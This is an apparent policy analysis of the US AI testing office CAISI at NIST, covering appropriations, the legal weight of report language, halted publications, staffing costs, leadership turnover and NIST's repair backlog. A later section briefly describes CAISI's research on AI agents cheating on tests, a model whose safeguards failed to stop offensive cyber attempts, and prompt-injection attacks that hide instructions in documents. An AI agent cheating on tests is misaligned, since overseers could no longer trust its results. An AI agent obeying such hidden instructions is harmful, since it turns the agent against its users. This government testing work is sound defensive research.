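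| Stage | The institute, $ million | NIST total, $ million |
|---|---|---|
| FY2024 final | Up to 10 | 1,460 (1,157) |
| FY2025 request | A share of a 47.7 increase for AI | 1,498.5 |
| FY2025 final | No sum set | 1,157.0 |
| FY2026 request | No sum given | 831.9 |
| FY2026 House committee | Directions on evaluating Chinese and US AI | 1,280 |
| FY2026 Senate committee | Directions on evaluating AI models, including foreign ones | 1,605 |
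| FY2026 final | Up to 10, within at least 55 for AI | 1,847.1 (1,183.9) |
| FY2027 request | 27 or 28 | 854.0 |
| FY2027 House committee | Not named in NIST's part of the bill | 1,299.8 (1,025.2) |
| FY2027 Senate draft | Not named in the summary | About 1,100 |

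## How spending bills stood in for a founding law

A founding law usually gives an agency a name, duties, a place in the government and a list of things it must report to Congress. The institute has none of these in statute. For FY2026, Congress provided a rough substitute in the joint explanatory statement that accompanies the spending act and in the House and Senate committee reports behind it.

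### What Congress asked for

The statement opens with a rule that language in the two committee reports "carries the same weight" as the statement itself, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee, unless the statement or the act contradicts it. The rule therefore adds several longer passages, which the committees published in 2025, to the statement's one short paragraph on AI.

That paragraph sets the $10 million maximum for CAISI and the $55 million minimum for AI research. It also gives CAISI's purpose, which is to "advance AI research, standards, and testing". Congress left NIST to decide how to divide the money among those three activities.

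Six months earlier, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Departments of Commerce and Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2026* (2025) had included $6 million for CAISI, in addition to the FY2024 level of funding for NIST's other AI research. In the final text, negotiators raised the sum to $10 million but weakened the commitment by adding "up to" and counting the money as part of the AI total.

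The statement also adopts three directions on testing, citing each by its heading. The House direction concerns the evaluation of Chinese and US AI capabilities. One of the two Senate directions supports NIST's continuing work on evaluating AI models, including tests of accuracy, robustness (whether a model still works under unusual conditions) and interpretability (whether people can tell why it gives an answer). It also directs NIST to coordinate that work with other agencies, universities and industry.

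The other Senate direction, on foreign models, is much more specific. NIST must assess the capabilities and national security risks of advanced models from foreign adversaries, including China. Senators wanted NIST to have secure testing environments and benchmarks for comparing foreign models with American ones, and to track what drives progress, such as computing power and access to data. They also directed NIST to "publish regular unclassified assessments" for policymakers.

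Another Senate passage, on safety testing, still counts under the opening rule even though the statement does not list its heading. The exception is its $6 million, which the final figure replaced. The committee directs NIST to prioritize testing for AI capabilities that could cause "large-scale catastrophic harm". It also "encourages" NIST to build the capacity to test the most capable models before their release, and to work toward doing so with companies during FY2026. Appropriators use "directs" when they expect an agency to act, and the weaker "encourages" when they would like it to.

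The Senate directions are addressed to NIST. CAISI was the obvious office to carry them out, but NIST could have given the work to another of its laboratories and still complied.

The rest of the protection came from general clauses that cover every agency in the bill. Programs that the statement or either report mentions "shall not be subject to reductions or reprogramming without prior approval of the Committees". If the House and Senate committees give different answers to a request and the agency cannot reconcile them, the disputed items count as unapproved. Agencies must not submit new reprogramming notices after July 1 except in extraordinary circumstances. They must submit a spending plan signed by the agency head within 45 days of the act. They must also notify the committees by letter 45 days before any layoffs. The House committee had wanted 30 days' notice and the Senate committee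 90.

CAISI has no founding law, but the spending bills did much of what one would do. They gave CAISI a set amount of money and a subject to work on, and anyone at the Commerce Department who wanted to cut it would have to deal with the appropriations committees.

### Which of it is law

Courts cannot hold NIST to most of these instructions. The Supreme Court considered a similar arrangement in *Lincoln v. Vigil* (1993). The Indian Health Service had run a treatment program for disabled Native American children in the Southwest and paid for it from its general appropriation. Congress knew about the program but had never appropriated money for it by name. In 1985 the Service ended the treatment to move the staff to a national program, and families sued.

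The Court ruled unanimously for the Service. The justices held that when Congress provides a lump sum, the agency decides how to divide the money, and courts cannot review that decision under the usual law on agency action. Committee reports may show what Congress expected, but they create no legal duty. Congress can restrict the agency by writing the restriction into the statute. The Court added that an agency may face "grave political consequences" if it ignores Congress's expectations.

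CAISI's legal position is similar to that of the children's program. NIST funds it from a lump sum in the STRS account, and Congress describes it only in documents that accompany the spending bills. If NIST closed CAISI and spent the $10 million on its other laboratories, a company or research group that relied on CAISI's tests probably could not successfully challenge the decision in court.

Congress gave a figure for CAISI, but sums in committee reports bind an agency only if the act itself adopts them, as the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, explains in its manual *Principles of Federal Appropriations Law*. In GAO's leading decision, from 1975, House and Senate negotiators had written in their report that the Navy should adapt the fighter plane the Air Force had chosen. The Navy picked another design, and the losing contractor, LTV, protested.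 GAO found that the Navy had not broken the law, because the instruction was in the report and not in the act.

Section 4 of the FY2026 act gives the explanatory statement the same effect as a statement from a House–Senate conference. Such a statement has no binding force of its own, as the Navy's case showed. Congress routinely uses this clause when leaders negotiate a bill without a formal conference. The Congressional Record's *Explanatory Statement Submitted by Mr. Cole* (2026) describes an equivalent section 4 in that year's spending act for the Treasury and the State Department.

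Congress included a sentence in the act that makes the list for NIST's outside projects binding, but it included no such sentence about CAISI.

Two of the general clauses depend on the act. Section 528 covers spending plans, and section 505 covers reprogramming and some changes in organization.

| What Congress asked for | Where it appears | Binding in law? |
|---|---|---|
| Spend up to $10 million on CAISI | Explanatory statement | No |
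| Spend at least $55 million on AI research | Explanatory statement | No |
| Evaluate AI models and publish assessments | Committee reports | No |
| Get committee approval before cutting a named program | Explanatory statement | No |
| Warn the committees 45 days before layoffs | Explanatory statement | No |
| Submit a spending plan within 45 days | Section 528 of the act | Yes |
| Notify the committees before reprogramming money | Section 505 of the act | Yes |

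The rule on committee approval would be constitutionally doubtful even if Congress had put it in the act. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court held that Congress can overrule the executive branch only by passing a law, which the president may veto. Administrations of both parties have since treated such rules as requests for notice. Agencies usually wait for approval anyway, because the same committees write next year's spending bill.

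The clause on layoffs adds little to existing law. A separate statute requires agencies to give employees 60 days' written notice of a reduction in force, so staff should already have been notified by the time the committees were. Neither rule applies when an official resigns or the White House removes a director, both of which happened at CAISI in 2026.

### Why the institute stayed out of the bill's text

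The House rule against unauthorized spending gives appropriators a reason to cover an office like CAISI in a committee report instead of the spending bill itself. House members can also object to provisions that change existing law, and Senate Rule XVI places similar limits on floor amendments.

These objections apply to the text of a bill. The bill's paragraph on NIST's laboratories names only the STRS account, which has a legal basis in the NIST Act and, through FY2027, in the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, so a member who opposed the institute would find nothing there to strike. This arrangement spared the institute a procedural fight each year, but it also meant that the institute's funding had no legal force. The rule against changing existing law also made it hard for appropriators to write a founding statute into their bill.

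### How the committees enforce what they write

Courts will not enforce report language, so the committees have to enforce it themselves. The House Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2026* (2025) describes reprogramming as a matter of "comity", or mutual respect, between Congress and the executive branch. The committee warns that if that respect fails, it may write detailed limits into the law and take away agencies' freedom to move money. Programs would then "become absolutes" that only a new act could change.

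That threat matters to an agency such as NIST, which runs dozens of programs from one account and often needs to adjust them. Like section 528, the full-year stopgap law for FY2025 required spending plans, but the Senate Appropriations Committee complained that the Commerce Department, NASA and the National Science Foundation had "failed to provide substantive spending plans". In response, it proposed reducing their powers to transfer money.

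The penalty was mild. In the final FY2026 agreement, negotiators rejected the Senate's proposal to end the transfer authority of one Commerce agency, the Minority Business Development Agency. NIST's FY2026 spending plan was still under review in the executive branch after the legal deadline. Commerce had fallen short of a binding requirement one year and appeared to be late with it the next. This suggests that putting an instruction in the act makes it enforceable only if Congress is willing to respond to a breach.

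### An extra million dollars

Congress allowed up to $10 million for CAISI in FY2026, but NIST's own accounting, as listed by Gates and Szakal in June 2026, put CAISI's existing funding at $11.0 million. They gave no reason for the difference.

Neither the adjustment in NIST's FY2027 request nor the institute's award from the Technology Modernization Fund explains the $1 million difference. The adjustment is $0.947 million, but it comes on top of the $11 million. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an analysis in the AI policy publication Transformer, describes the award as a $10 million loan split over two years. Adding $5 million to the annual appropriation gives about $15 million, Transformer's figure for CAISI's total resources in 2026.

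The most likely explanation is still that NIST added $1 million from its general laboratory money, since its figure for all AI work was also $1 million higher. NIST may also have carried the figure over from FY2025, when Congress set no ceiling.

Either way, NIST could argue that it had followed the instruction. The statement says that up to $10 million "is to expand" NIST's AI efforts through CAISI. NIST could read that as a limit only on money for expansion and pay for some of CAISI's existing work from the rest of the account. The $10 million reads more naturally as a limit for CAISI as a whole, and members of Congress and the press have treated it that way.

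Federal law forbids officials to spend more than an appropriation allows. If Congress had put the same words in the act, exceeding the limit could have led to disciplinary action and a report to Congress and the president, neither of which follows from exceeding a limit in the explanatory statement.

NIST may still have had to send the committees a letter. The House committee describes section 505 as requiring notice of an increase of more than $500,000 or 10%, whichever is less, and the Senate committee uses $500,000 or 5%. For a $10 million program, both thresholds are $500,000, half the apparent increase. Notice is also required for any increase to an activity for which Congress has "denied or restricted" funds, and a ceiling is arguably a restriction. All of this assumes that CAISI counts as its own program for these purposes rather than as one part of NIST's AI work.

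The amount is small, but it shows that the ceiling was soft.

### A new name

Congress has used the administration's chosen name each time. Six weeks after Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the AI Safety Institute into CAISI, the Senate committee adopted the new name in its report and mentioned the old one only to identify the office. The FY2026 statement, which took effect with the act in January, used the name "U.S. Center for AI Standards and Innovation". By mid-October the office was called CAISSI.

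Renaming the institute does not cut off its money, because the act never mentions the institute. However, the House Appropriations Committee lists a reprogramming that "reorganizes or renames offices" among the changes that require at least 15 days' notice to the committees. Stopgap laws normally carry over the previous year's conditions, so that rule would have continued into FY2027.

President Trump signed the order on the term "Super Intelligence" on September 29, and Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) used the new name 13 days later, on October 12. Commerce could have met the deadline only by writing to the committees before the president signed. Even then, the committees would have learned of the decision but had no vote on it.

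### The halt to published reports

Publication was a harder test because Congress had given an explicit instruction. The Senate's direction to publish regular unclassified assessments took effect, as far as such language can, on January 23, 2026. Less than five months later, the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading AI models. *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) relayed this from a Wall Street Journal report based on several people familiar with the matter.

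The halt followed a June 2 executive order that gave much of the testing to national security agencies. According to Budd's letter to White House officials (*CAISI Letter*, 2026), the order told the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities. The NSA's director would decide when to share the results with AI developers and researchers.

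The CJS bill funds none of those three agencies, and a direction to NIST about unclassified reports does not apply to them. The administration could therefore move the most sensitive testing outside the scope of Congress's instruction without formally contradicting it.

The administration had a reasonable case for some secrecy, because a detailed account of how a model finds software weaknesses could help attackers as well as defenders. Budd, a Republican, accepted the need to protect critical systems and praised the NSA's expertise. But he argued that published tests help American researchers and deter businesses from using unsafe Chinese models, and he asked the White House to allow publication "to the extent possible".

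Publication did not stop completely either. In July, NIST's website carried a preliminary assessment by CAISI and the UK institute of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The evaluators found that the model's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting offensive cyber operations. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, cited that assessment in an August 13 letter to Lutnick, but objected that CAISI's latest evaluations no longer included results on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models (Khanna 2026).

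Khanna asked Lutnick to explain by September 1 why the administration had blocked CAISI's reports and why CAISI had removed documents about its testing agreements with technology companies. Other lawmakers raised broader complaints that month. Sen. Mark Warner and four other Democratic senators questioned the standards the administration used to judge whether a model threatened national security, according to his office's *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026). The U.S. Senate's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) called for a public process for evaluating frontier models, which it argued "requires a statutory framework".

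Neither Budd nor Khanna mentioned that Congress had directed NIST to publish, though this was an obvious argument for them to use. Khanna relied instead on the administration's AI Action Plan, which directed CAISI to publish evaluations of Chinese models "as appropriate". That phrase leaves the choice to the administration. Perhaps they did not know about the Senate's direction, which is one sentence in a report of more than 200 pages. They may also have thought that the president's plan would carry more weight with his officials.

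The direction was also loosely written. "Regular" sets no schedule, and one joint assessment in July could pass as partial compliance. In the same explanatory statement, Congress required NIST to provide quarterly briefings on its semiconductor programs and quarterly updates on its building maintenance backlog. The committees could quickly notice if one of those was late, which was harder with the AI assessments because they had no deadline.

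By November, the center had stopped publishing its research and the White House had not responded to specific questions about it, according to an Associated Press report in ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026).

### Reporting to the White House

In the same Associated Press story, two former officials, speaking anonymously, said CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The institute formally remained part of the Commerce Department.

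In October, Reuters had relayed a more detailed account from the news site The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, Lutnick had invited the two men to help manage the institute. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with Commerce and the need to bring CAISI's leaders closer to decisions on AI.

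Section 505 covers the relocation of an office or its employees, at least when the change involves reprogramming money. If the three officials formally moved, Commerce probably had to notify the committees. An informal reporting line is harder to bring under the section, because Commerce could keep the staff in the same posts, with the same pay from the same account, while they took instructions from someone else.

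GAO has held since 1985 that an agency generally may not lend employees to another office for free, unless the work relates to the lending agency's own mission or the cost is negligible. Testing AI models for the White House would probably count as part of NIST's mission, but general policy advice might not.

The arrangement also weakens the committees' control over the institute. The CJS bill funds Kratsios's office, which receives $8 million a year according to the House Science Committee (2026), less than the ceiling for CAISI. A different bill funds Cairncross's office. If the appropriators who wrote the evaluation directions wanted to respond to a decision by Cairncross, NIST's budget would be the easiest for them to cut.

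Outsiders may also find it harder to see what the institute is doing. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that Cairncross's office declined to hand over key documents about the government's voluntary testing program. In September, the administration had reached an agreement about those records with the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project, which had sued for them.

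Congress could write a rule for this kind of change. Section 608 of the spending act that covers the Treasury requires agencies to give the committees accurate charts of their offices' reporting structure, according to the Congressional Record. A similar requirement for CAISI would at least have forced the administration to say whom the center's officials answered to.

### Protected or exposed

The spending documents arguably protected the institute. President Trump's FY2026 budget would have cut NIST's laboratories deeply and gave no figure for CAISI. Congress responded with a figure, a list of tasks and a rule against cutting programs it had mentioned. CAISI received slightly more than its maximum, and the next budget request was for more than double its funding. Transformer concluded in a 2026 analysis that CAISI was not under threat.

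The directions also gave the institute work that both parties valued. A Republican who disliked the phrase "AI safety" could still want the government to examine Chinese models, and the Senate committee listed that task alongside the testing for catastrophic risks that had motivated the institute's creation. Budd's letter shows that this work had Republican support.

But the institute also survived FY2025, apparently with about the same funding, even though Congress set no figure for it that year. The simplest reading is that both administrations wanted the institute to exist, and that their support mattered more to its survival than the wording of the FY2026 documents. Trump's AI Action Plan gave CAISI tasks six months before Congress finished the FY2026 act.

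The administration and Congress's written instructions clearly diverged on publication, and the administration largely got its way. Transformer judged that the White House had "sidelined" CAISI, though it saw no threat to the center's existence. The center had only a peripheral part in the government's decisions to restrict two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, even though it appears to have tested the model at issue days beforehand. No law required anyone to consult its findings, and report language about NIST's research could not require the White House or the Commerce Department's export officials to do so.

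The same arrangement may still help the institute's finances. The Associated Press reported that critics feared political officials would alter or mute the institute's findings, while others thought closeness to the president could bring it more prominence and perhaps more money. An administration that relies on the institute has a reason to fund it but less reason to let it publish results that embarrass the government or a favored company.

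A founding law would close some of these gaps. It could fix the institute's place within NIST, assign it duties by name and set dates for public reports, and the administration would need a new act to change any of these. The House Science Committee's *Chairman Babin Applauds Committee Passage of Bipartisan AI Legislation* describes one such bill, H.R. 9363, which would establish a Center for AI Security and Innovation at NIST. Such a law would still need exceptions for classified results, which officials could apply broadly. It would also depend on the same committees that let Commerce miss the spending plans required by law.

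## Staff and leadership on a $10 million budget

A founding law could protect the institute's place in NIST, but the number of people it can employ depends on its budget. Ten million dollars a year pays for between 17 and 29 employees, depending on how much goes to computing and outside contracts.

### How many people work there

The institute started very small. In February 2024 the Commerce Department named two leaders, director Elizabeth Kelly and chief technology officer Elham Tabassi. The department named five more that April, including Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, as head of AI safety, according to NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*.

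Later staff numbers are harder to determine because the main tables in the FY2027 budget submission combine CAISI with other AI staff. For FY2026, NIST counted 93 AI posts and 82 full-time equivalents, a measure of time worked in which two half-time employees count as one. CAISI had $11 million of the $56 million for this work, and a proportional share of the posts would be about 18. Transformer reported in July 2026 that the UK institute had more than three times CAISI's staff.

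NIST seems to have been hiring for AI in FY2026. Its FY2027 tables add four full-time equivalents to the AI program, and to no other laboratory program, because posts funded for only part of FY2026 would count for the whole of FY2027. NIST usually counts a new post as about three quarters of a full-time equivalent in its first year, so the four added imply roughly 15 new posts. Some or all of these may have been in parts of NIST outside CAISI.

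### What one employee costs

Two think tanks have estimated what the institute's staff cost. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), a report from the Center for a New American Security, puts the figure at $342,000 a year per employee. It assumes a salary of $190,000, close to the top of the ordinary federal scale, then adds 30% of that ($57,000) for benefits and 50% ($95,000) for overhead, such as office space and administration.

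The Institute for Progress reached almost the same figure with a different method. It multiplied a salary of $195,200 by 1.8 to get about $350,000. The multiplier comes from NIST's FY2025 budget submission, in which the agency's internal operating costs were 1.78 times its salaries.

The two differ more on non-staff costs. The Institute for Progress starts with $350,000 per employee and adds 10% for other overhead, then adds 18% of the new total (10% for contracts and grants and 8% for computing), which brings the cost to about $454,000 per employee. For a staff of 100, the Center for a New American Security would add $20 million for contracts, grants, events and travel, and $5 million for computing, which brings the cost to $592,000 per employee.

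| What the budget covers | Cost per employee | Staff on $10 million | Staff on $28 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay, benefits and basic overhead only | $342,000 | 29 | 82 |
| Contracts and computing at the Institute for Progress's rates | $454,000 | 22 | 62 |
| Contracts and computing at the Center for a New American Security's rates | $592,000 | 17 | 47 |

These estimates assume a team of well-paid specialists. The Institute for Progress acknowledges that using one high salary for everyone overstates the cost of administrative staff and understates the cost of senior researchers. NIST expects to pay less. Its FY2027 request includes about $205,000 in pay and benefits per added full-time equivalent, compared with $247,000 in the Center for a New American Security's model. But the whole increase comes to $472,000 for each of the 34 new posts, close to the $454,000 in the table. The best guess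 is therefore that the current budget would support a little over 20 people and the requested budget about 60.

At either think tank's rates, a $10 million institute would have only $680,000 to $850,000 a year left for computing, and testing costs more as evaluators give models longer tasks and more attempts at them.

The institute's $15 million total for FY2026, which includes half of its $10 million award from the Technology Modernization Fund, would pay for about 33 people at $454,000 each. However, agencies must usually repay these awards in full over five years, according to *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*. By November 2025, NIST had received almost 60% of the award and had repaid 20%, but it was unclear which account the repayments came from. If the institute had to repay $2 million a year from its own appropriation, it could afford four fewer people.

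### Pay limits and hiring powers

In December 2025 CAISI advertised for an AI research scientist to work in Washington or San Francisco. NIST's *Apply on USAJobs* listed a salary range of $120,579 to $195,200. The upper figure is the legal maximum on the ordinary federal pay scale for 2025. That year OpenAI and Anthropic commonly advertised research jobs with base salaries above $300,000, and they also give employees shares. A researcher moving from either company to CAISI would probably have lost at least a third of their salary, not counting the shares.

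Kratsios, the president's science adviser, acknowledged at a House hearing in July 2026 that people with the skills to test models could easily earn more in the private sector, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. He wanted CAISI to recruit them for "tours of duty", a few years of public service before they return to industry, and said this would take more resources.

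NIST can hire outside the ordinary rules in several ways. The Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025) examined the main ways federal agencies can do this and found that each of the most promising has significant limits.

| Route | What it allows | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Senior scientific and technical posts | Pay above the ordinary maximum | Pay stopped at about $226,000 in 2025 |
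| Schedule A appointments | Hiring without the usual competition | Does not raise the pay limit |
| Expert and consultant appointments | Temporary help from people in the private sector | They may not do work that regular employees already do |
| Intergovernmental Personnel Act | Loans of staff from universities, nonprofits and state governments, with shared costs | Excludes for-profit companies |
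| Details from other agencies | Loans of federal employees | The lending agency has to spare them |

The exclusion of for-profit companies matters most, because much of the expertise is at the companies that build the models. The exclusion is reasonable, since an engineer on loan from one developer could test a competitor's unreleased model. But while CAISI can borrow a university professor fairly easily, an engineer from OpenAI would normally have to resign and take the pay cut.

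With $28 million, CAISI could hire more people at the pay limit of $195,200, but it would still need special authority to offer one of them $220,000. If everyone earned $226,000 and overhead rose in proportion, a $10 million budget would support about 19 people instead of 22.

Even so, the institute is widely thought to have some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, according to Transformer, and Christiano was still there in July 2026. A few people will give up a lot of income for this work, but NIST was not sure it could find enough of them. In March 2026 it asked its outside advisory committee how to recruit talented AI researchers faster.

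### What the institute gets for free

The institute's most valuable resource, which does not appear in its budget, is permission from AI companies to test their models before the public can use them. In its March 2026 presentation to the committee, NIST (2026) listed agreements with three leading AI developers that provide this early access and continue after release. The companies also waive their terms of service so that CAISI's staff can try to make a model ignore its safety rules, which ordinary customers may not do. In return, CAISI confidentially shares its results, which the developers can use to improve their safeguards.

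CAISI added to these arrangements in May 2026 with agreements covering Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST said they provide for joint research as well as testing. Joint research uses the time of engineers whom the companies pay. No appropriation could buy equivalent access, since developers do not have to show unreleased models to anyone.

Other organizations contribute benchmarks and data, often through cooperative research and development agreements, under which a federal laboratory may provide an outside partner with staff and equipment but not money. CAISI's partners include the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio, and Carnegie Mellon University. Scale AI, which supplies data to AI developers, published a benchmark called DualChem through its partnership with CAISI in October 2026. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*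 (2026) reported that the benchmark should help government agencies judge the risks of AI models in chemistry.

CAISI also draws on experts elsewhere in the government. It chairs the Testing Risks of AI for National Security task force, whose members include the National Security Agency, the National Institutes of Health and the departments of Energy and Homeland Security. These agencies have access to classified information and employ specialists in weapons and disease whom CAISI could not afford to hire.

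This help makes $10 million go further, but the institute still needs staff to use it. They have to run the tests, read long records of what a model did, and check whether a poor score reflects the model or a badly written question. Companies also provide the access voluntarily, and one that disliked the institute's findings could withdraw it.

### What a small staff has produced

Some of the institute's best-documented work concerns AI agents, systems that carry out tasks such as reading email and editing files. An attacker can trick an agent into following instructions hidden in a document. To study this, the staff built a copy of Google's office software and used language models to fill it with thousands of realistic files. They published their first experiments in January 2025 and released the improved test code.

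The staff later built a system that automatically searches for better attacks. It keeps the most successful attempts, varies them and tries again to measure how much effort it takes to break a given model. According to NIST's presentation, ordinary security benchmarks often make models look safer than they are, because real attackers adapt. The presentation also reported that Chinese models were much more vulnerable than American ones.

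The institute has also evaluated several Chinese models, publishing reports on DeepSeek's models in September 2025, DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and GLM-5.2 that summer. It has published research on how agents cheat on tests, and guidance on automated evaluation, statistical methods and monitoring models after release. It received about 400 responses when it asked the public about the security of AI agents.

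This is a lot for an office of perhaps two dozen people, but far less than the administration has asked for. The AI Action Plan gave CAISI 17 tasks, ranging from security research to analysis of global competition, according to NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*. With 22 employees, CAISI would have 1.3 people per task, including managers and administrators.

The institute's effect on American models is harder to judge. Transformer found no vulnerabilities credited to CAISI in OpenAI's published safety documents for GPT-5.6 or Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable. CAISI may have reported some in confidence, but there is little public evidence that its early access changed those models before release.

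### Staff losses in 2025

In early 2025 the Trump administration set out to shrink the federal workforce. It dismissed many probationary employees, who are usually in their first year or two and have weaker job protection, and offered others paid leave until September if they resigned. NIST dismissed about 70 probationary employees in March, fewer than the nearly 500 that news reports had predicted in February.

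Dismissals, resignations and retirements together reduced NIST's count of posts. The FY2026 request listed 2,793 posts in the STRS account, while NIST's next submission listed 2,675 for 2025 and 2,450 for 2026. NIST lost these 343 posts even though Congress had refused the budget cut meant to eliminate 579.

Many of the posts cut between 2025 and 2026 were probably already empty. In FY2025 the account's staff worked the equivalent of 2,218 full-time jobs, 457 fewer than the number of posts, and NIST planned for slightly more in FY2026. The group of programs that includes AI, quantum science and biotechnology lost 3% of its posts between 2025 and 2026, compared with 8% for the whole account.

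A shortage of money does not explain these losses. The laboratories' funding held steady in FY2025, and the account ended the year with $81.0 million that NIST had not committed, up from $51.2 million. The increase was almost three times the institute's annual budget. Congress's late decision on funding may have delayed some spending, but an agency forced to cut staff for lack of money would not normally end the year with more uncommitted money than it had the year before.

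Kelly, the institute's first director, left in February 2025, soon after the change of president. Tabassi, its first chief technology officer, later moved to the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. Both left within about two years of the institute's founding, while its funding stayed roughly flat.

### A year of short-lived directors

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, to lead CAISI, but he was out within days. Transformer reported that the White House removed him on his fourth day, partly because of its hostility toward Anthropic. But a Commerce official said in The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026) that the department had decided to "move in a different direction" while Burns was still completing the hiring process.

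His replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term. Fall lasted about three months. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reported on July 20 that he had resigned. The Commerce Department confirmed his departure but did not explain it, according to Johnson, in *Director of Commerce AI standards office out after three months*. In his August letter to Commerce, Khanna wrote both that Fall had resigned and that the White House had reportedly ousted him.

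NIST director Arvind Raman, who already oversaw CAISI, then became its acting director while still running the rest of NIST. The center still had no permanent leader in early November and had lost other staff, according to the Associated Press story on ABC News.

A larger budget would probably not have prevented any of this. Burns had accepted the job despite the government's pay limits, so money did not keep him from doing it. The order to stop publishing reports saved little, because the center kept testing models and had already paid for the work. The decision to have senior officials answer to the White House was also political. The $10 million does explain the size of the staff, how many models they can test at once and how much they rely on outside help.

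The political decisions can still make the money harder to use. Many of the people best qualified to test advanced models have worked at Anthropic or one of its competitors. Anyone considering a move to the institute now has to accept a lower salary and the chance that a former employer will count against them, as it apparently did with Burns. If Congress approves the FY2027 increase, NIST will have to recruit enough of these people to fill 34 new posts.

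## NIST's buildings and repair backlog

Most of NIST's own buildings are old and in poor repair. This is a serious problem for the agency's laboratories but matters much less to the institute, which has its offices elsewhere and mostly needs computers, secure rooms and staff.

### What the assessments found

NIST's two main campuses have a combined 4.6 million square feet of floor space, about two thirds as much as the Pentagon. The larger campus, in Gaithersburg, Maryland, dates from the 1960s, and the other, in Boulder, Colorado, dates from the 1950s. Laboratories take up about 80% of the space.

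The fullest account of their condition is the National Academies' *Technical Assessment of the Capital Facility Needs* (2023), a study that Congress ordered. The study committee found that 63% of the research buildings and 69% of the others fell below the Commerce Department's standard, which uses a simple index:

condition index = 1 − (cost of needed repairs ÷ cost of replacing the building)

The department wants laboratories to score at least 90% and most other buildings at least 80%. A laboratory that would cost $100 million to replace therefore falls short if it needs more than $10 million of repairs. The index measures disrepair but not whether a building suits its purpose. Many of the older laboratories cannot hold temperature and humidity steady enough for modern measurement, and the committee concluded that restoring them to their original condition would not be enough.

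Power outages at NIST destroyed an electron microscope worth $6 million, and water leaks destroyed another worth $2.5 million, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP). In Boulder, winter air in an unrenovated laboratory was so dry that static electricity damaged radiation sensors intended for the Idaho and Los Alamos national laboratories. The staff lost three months before they fitted the room with home humidifiers.

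The National Academies reported that NIST's headquarters office building in Gaithersburg flooded six times between the start of 2021 and the committee's visit in March 2022. One leak on the 11th floor affected all but three of the floors below.

Many of the problems come from shared systems. The central utility plant in Gaithersburg lost 50,000 to 70,000 gallons a day through leaks in its water and steam lines, and the whole system shut down for several weeks in the summer of 2022. Boulder lost power about once a month. Researchers estimated that such problems reduced their productivity by 10% to 40%, typically about 20%, but the committee had no independent measure to check these estimates against.

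NIST's buildings deteriorated over decades. A NIST presentation with data up to 2017 shows that the agency's floor space grew 27% in 20 years while its facilities budget stayed roughly flat. It put the ten-year shortfall in maintenance funding at $598 million.

The Washington Post brought the problem to a wider audience in March 2024. More than a dozen current and former employees, Biden administration officials and others described black mold, repeated blackouts, leaks and unreliable internet connections, according to a summary by the Daily Caller News Foundation. The National Academies' study had already documented the leaks and blackouts, but President Biden had since given NIST a central part in making AI safe.

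### How large the backlog is

Vanek (2026) presented NIST's latest figure for its repair backlog, $678 million, to the agency's outside advisory committee in March, in *NIST Facilities and Boulder Campus Wildfire Preparedness*. House appropriators cited a backlog of $500 million at a hearing in 2021, and a member of the study committee put it at $834 million in February 2023, according to Federal News Network's *Leaky roofs, power outages are symptoms of deferred maintenance at NIST*.

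Vanek, the acting head of management resources, described the $678 million as "mission-critical" maintenance and as only the first wave of essential projects, so the figure does not show that NIST has completed $156 million of repairs since 2023. She put the additional cost of modernizing the campuses at several billion dollars.

Other federal agencies have the same problem. The Government Accountability Office has listed federal property management as a high-risk issue since 2003, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Deferred Maintenance and Repair at Civilian Agencies*. In 2025 it added the condition of buildings to that listing because agencies were putting off more and more maintenance, according to Hounsell's *GAO Spotlights Deferred Maintenance in Federal Buildings* (2025). That warning covers federal buildings in general, so the National Academies' study remains the main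 outside evidence on NIST's buildings.

NIST has made some repairs. In 2018 heavy rain and a burst pipe flooded the underground chamber of its Kibble balance, an instrument that helps define the kilogram. Workers eventually repaired the chamber, according to Physics Today's *Urgent measures are needed to shore up NIST's crumbling facilities*. In 2025 NIST finished repairing ventilation valves and a shielding plug at its research reactor. The largest current job is the Gaithersburg utility plant, which NIST is modernizing in phases because every laboratory on the campus depends on it. Vanek's presentation does not mention mold or internet connections, so it is unclear whether NIST has fixed those problems.

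### The construction account

The Construction of Research Facilities appropriation pays for NIST's buildings and is separate from the STRS account that funds the institute. One part is for new buildings and major renovations, generally projects above $40 million, and NIST last received money for those in 2018. The other part covers maintenance and smaller repairs.

| Construction account, $ million | FY2025 | FY2026 | FY2027 request |
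|---|---|---|---|
| Annual operating costs | about 53 | about 53 | 53.8 |
| Repair projects | about 34 | about 75 | 33.9 |
| Major renovations | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Buildings at outside institutions | 0 | 257.9 | 0 |
| Total | 87.8 | 385.9 | 87.8 |

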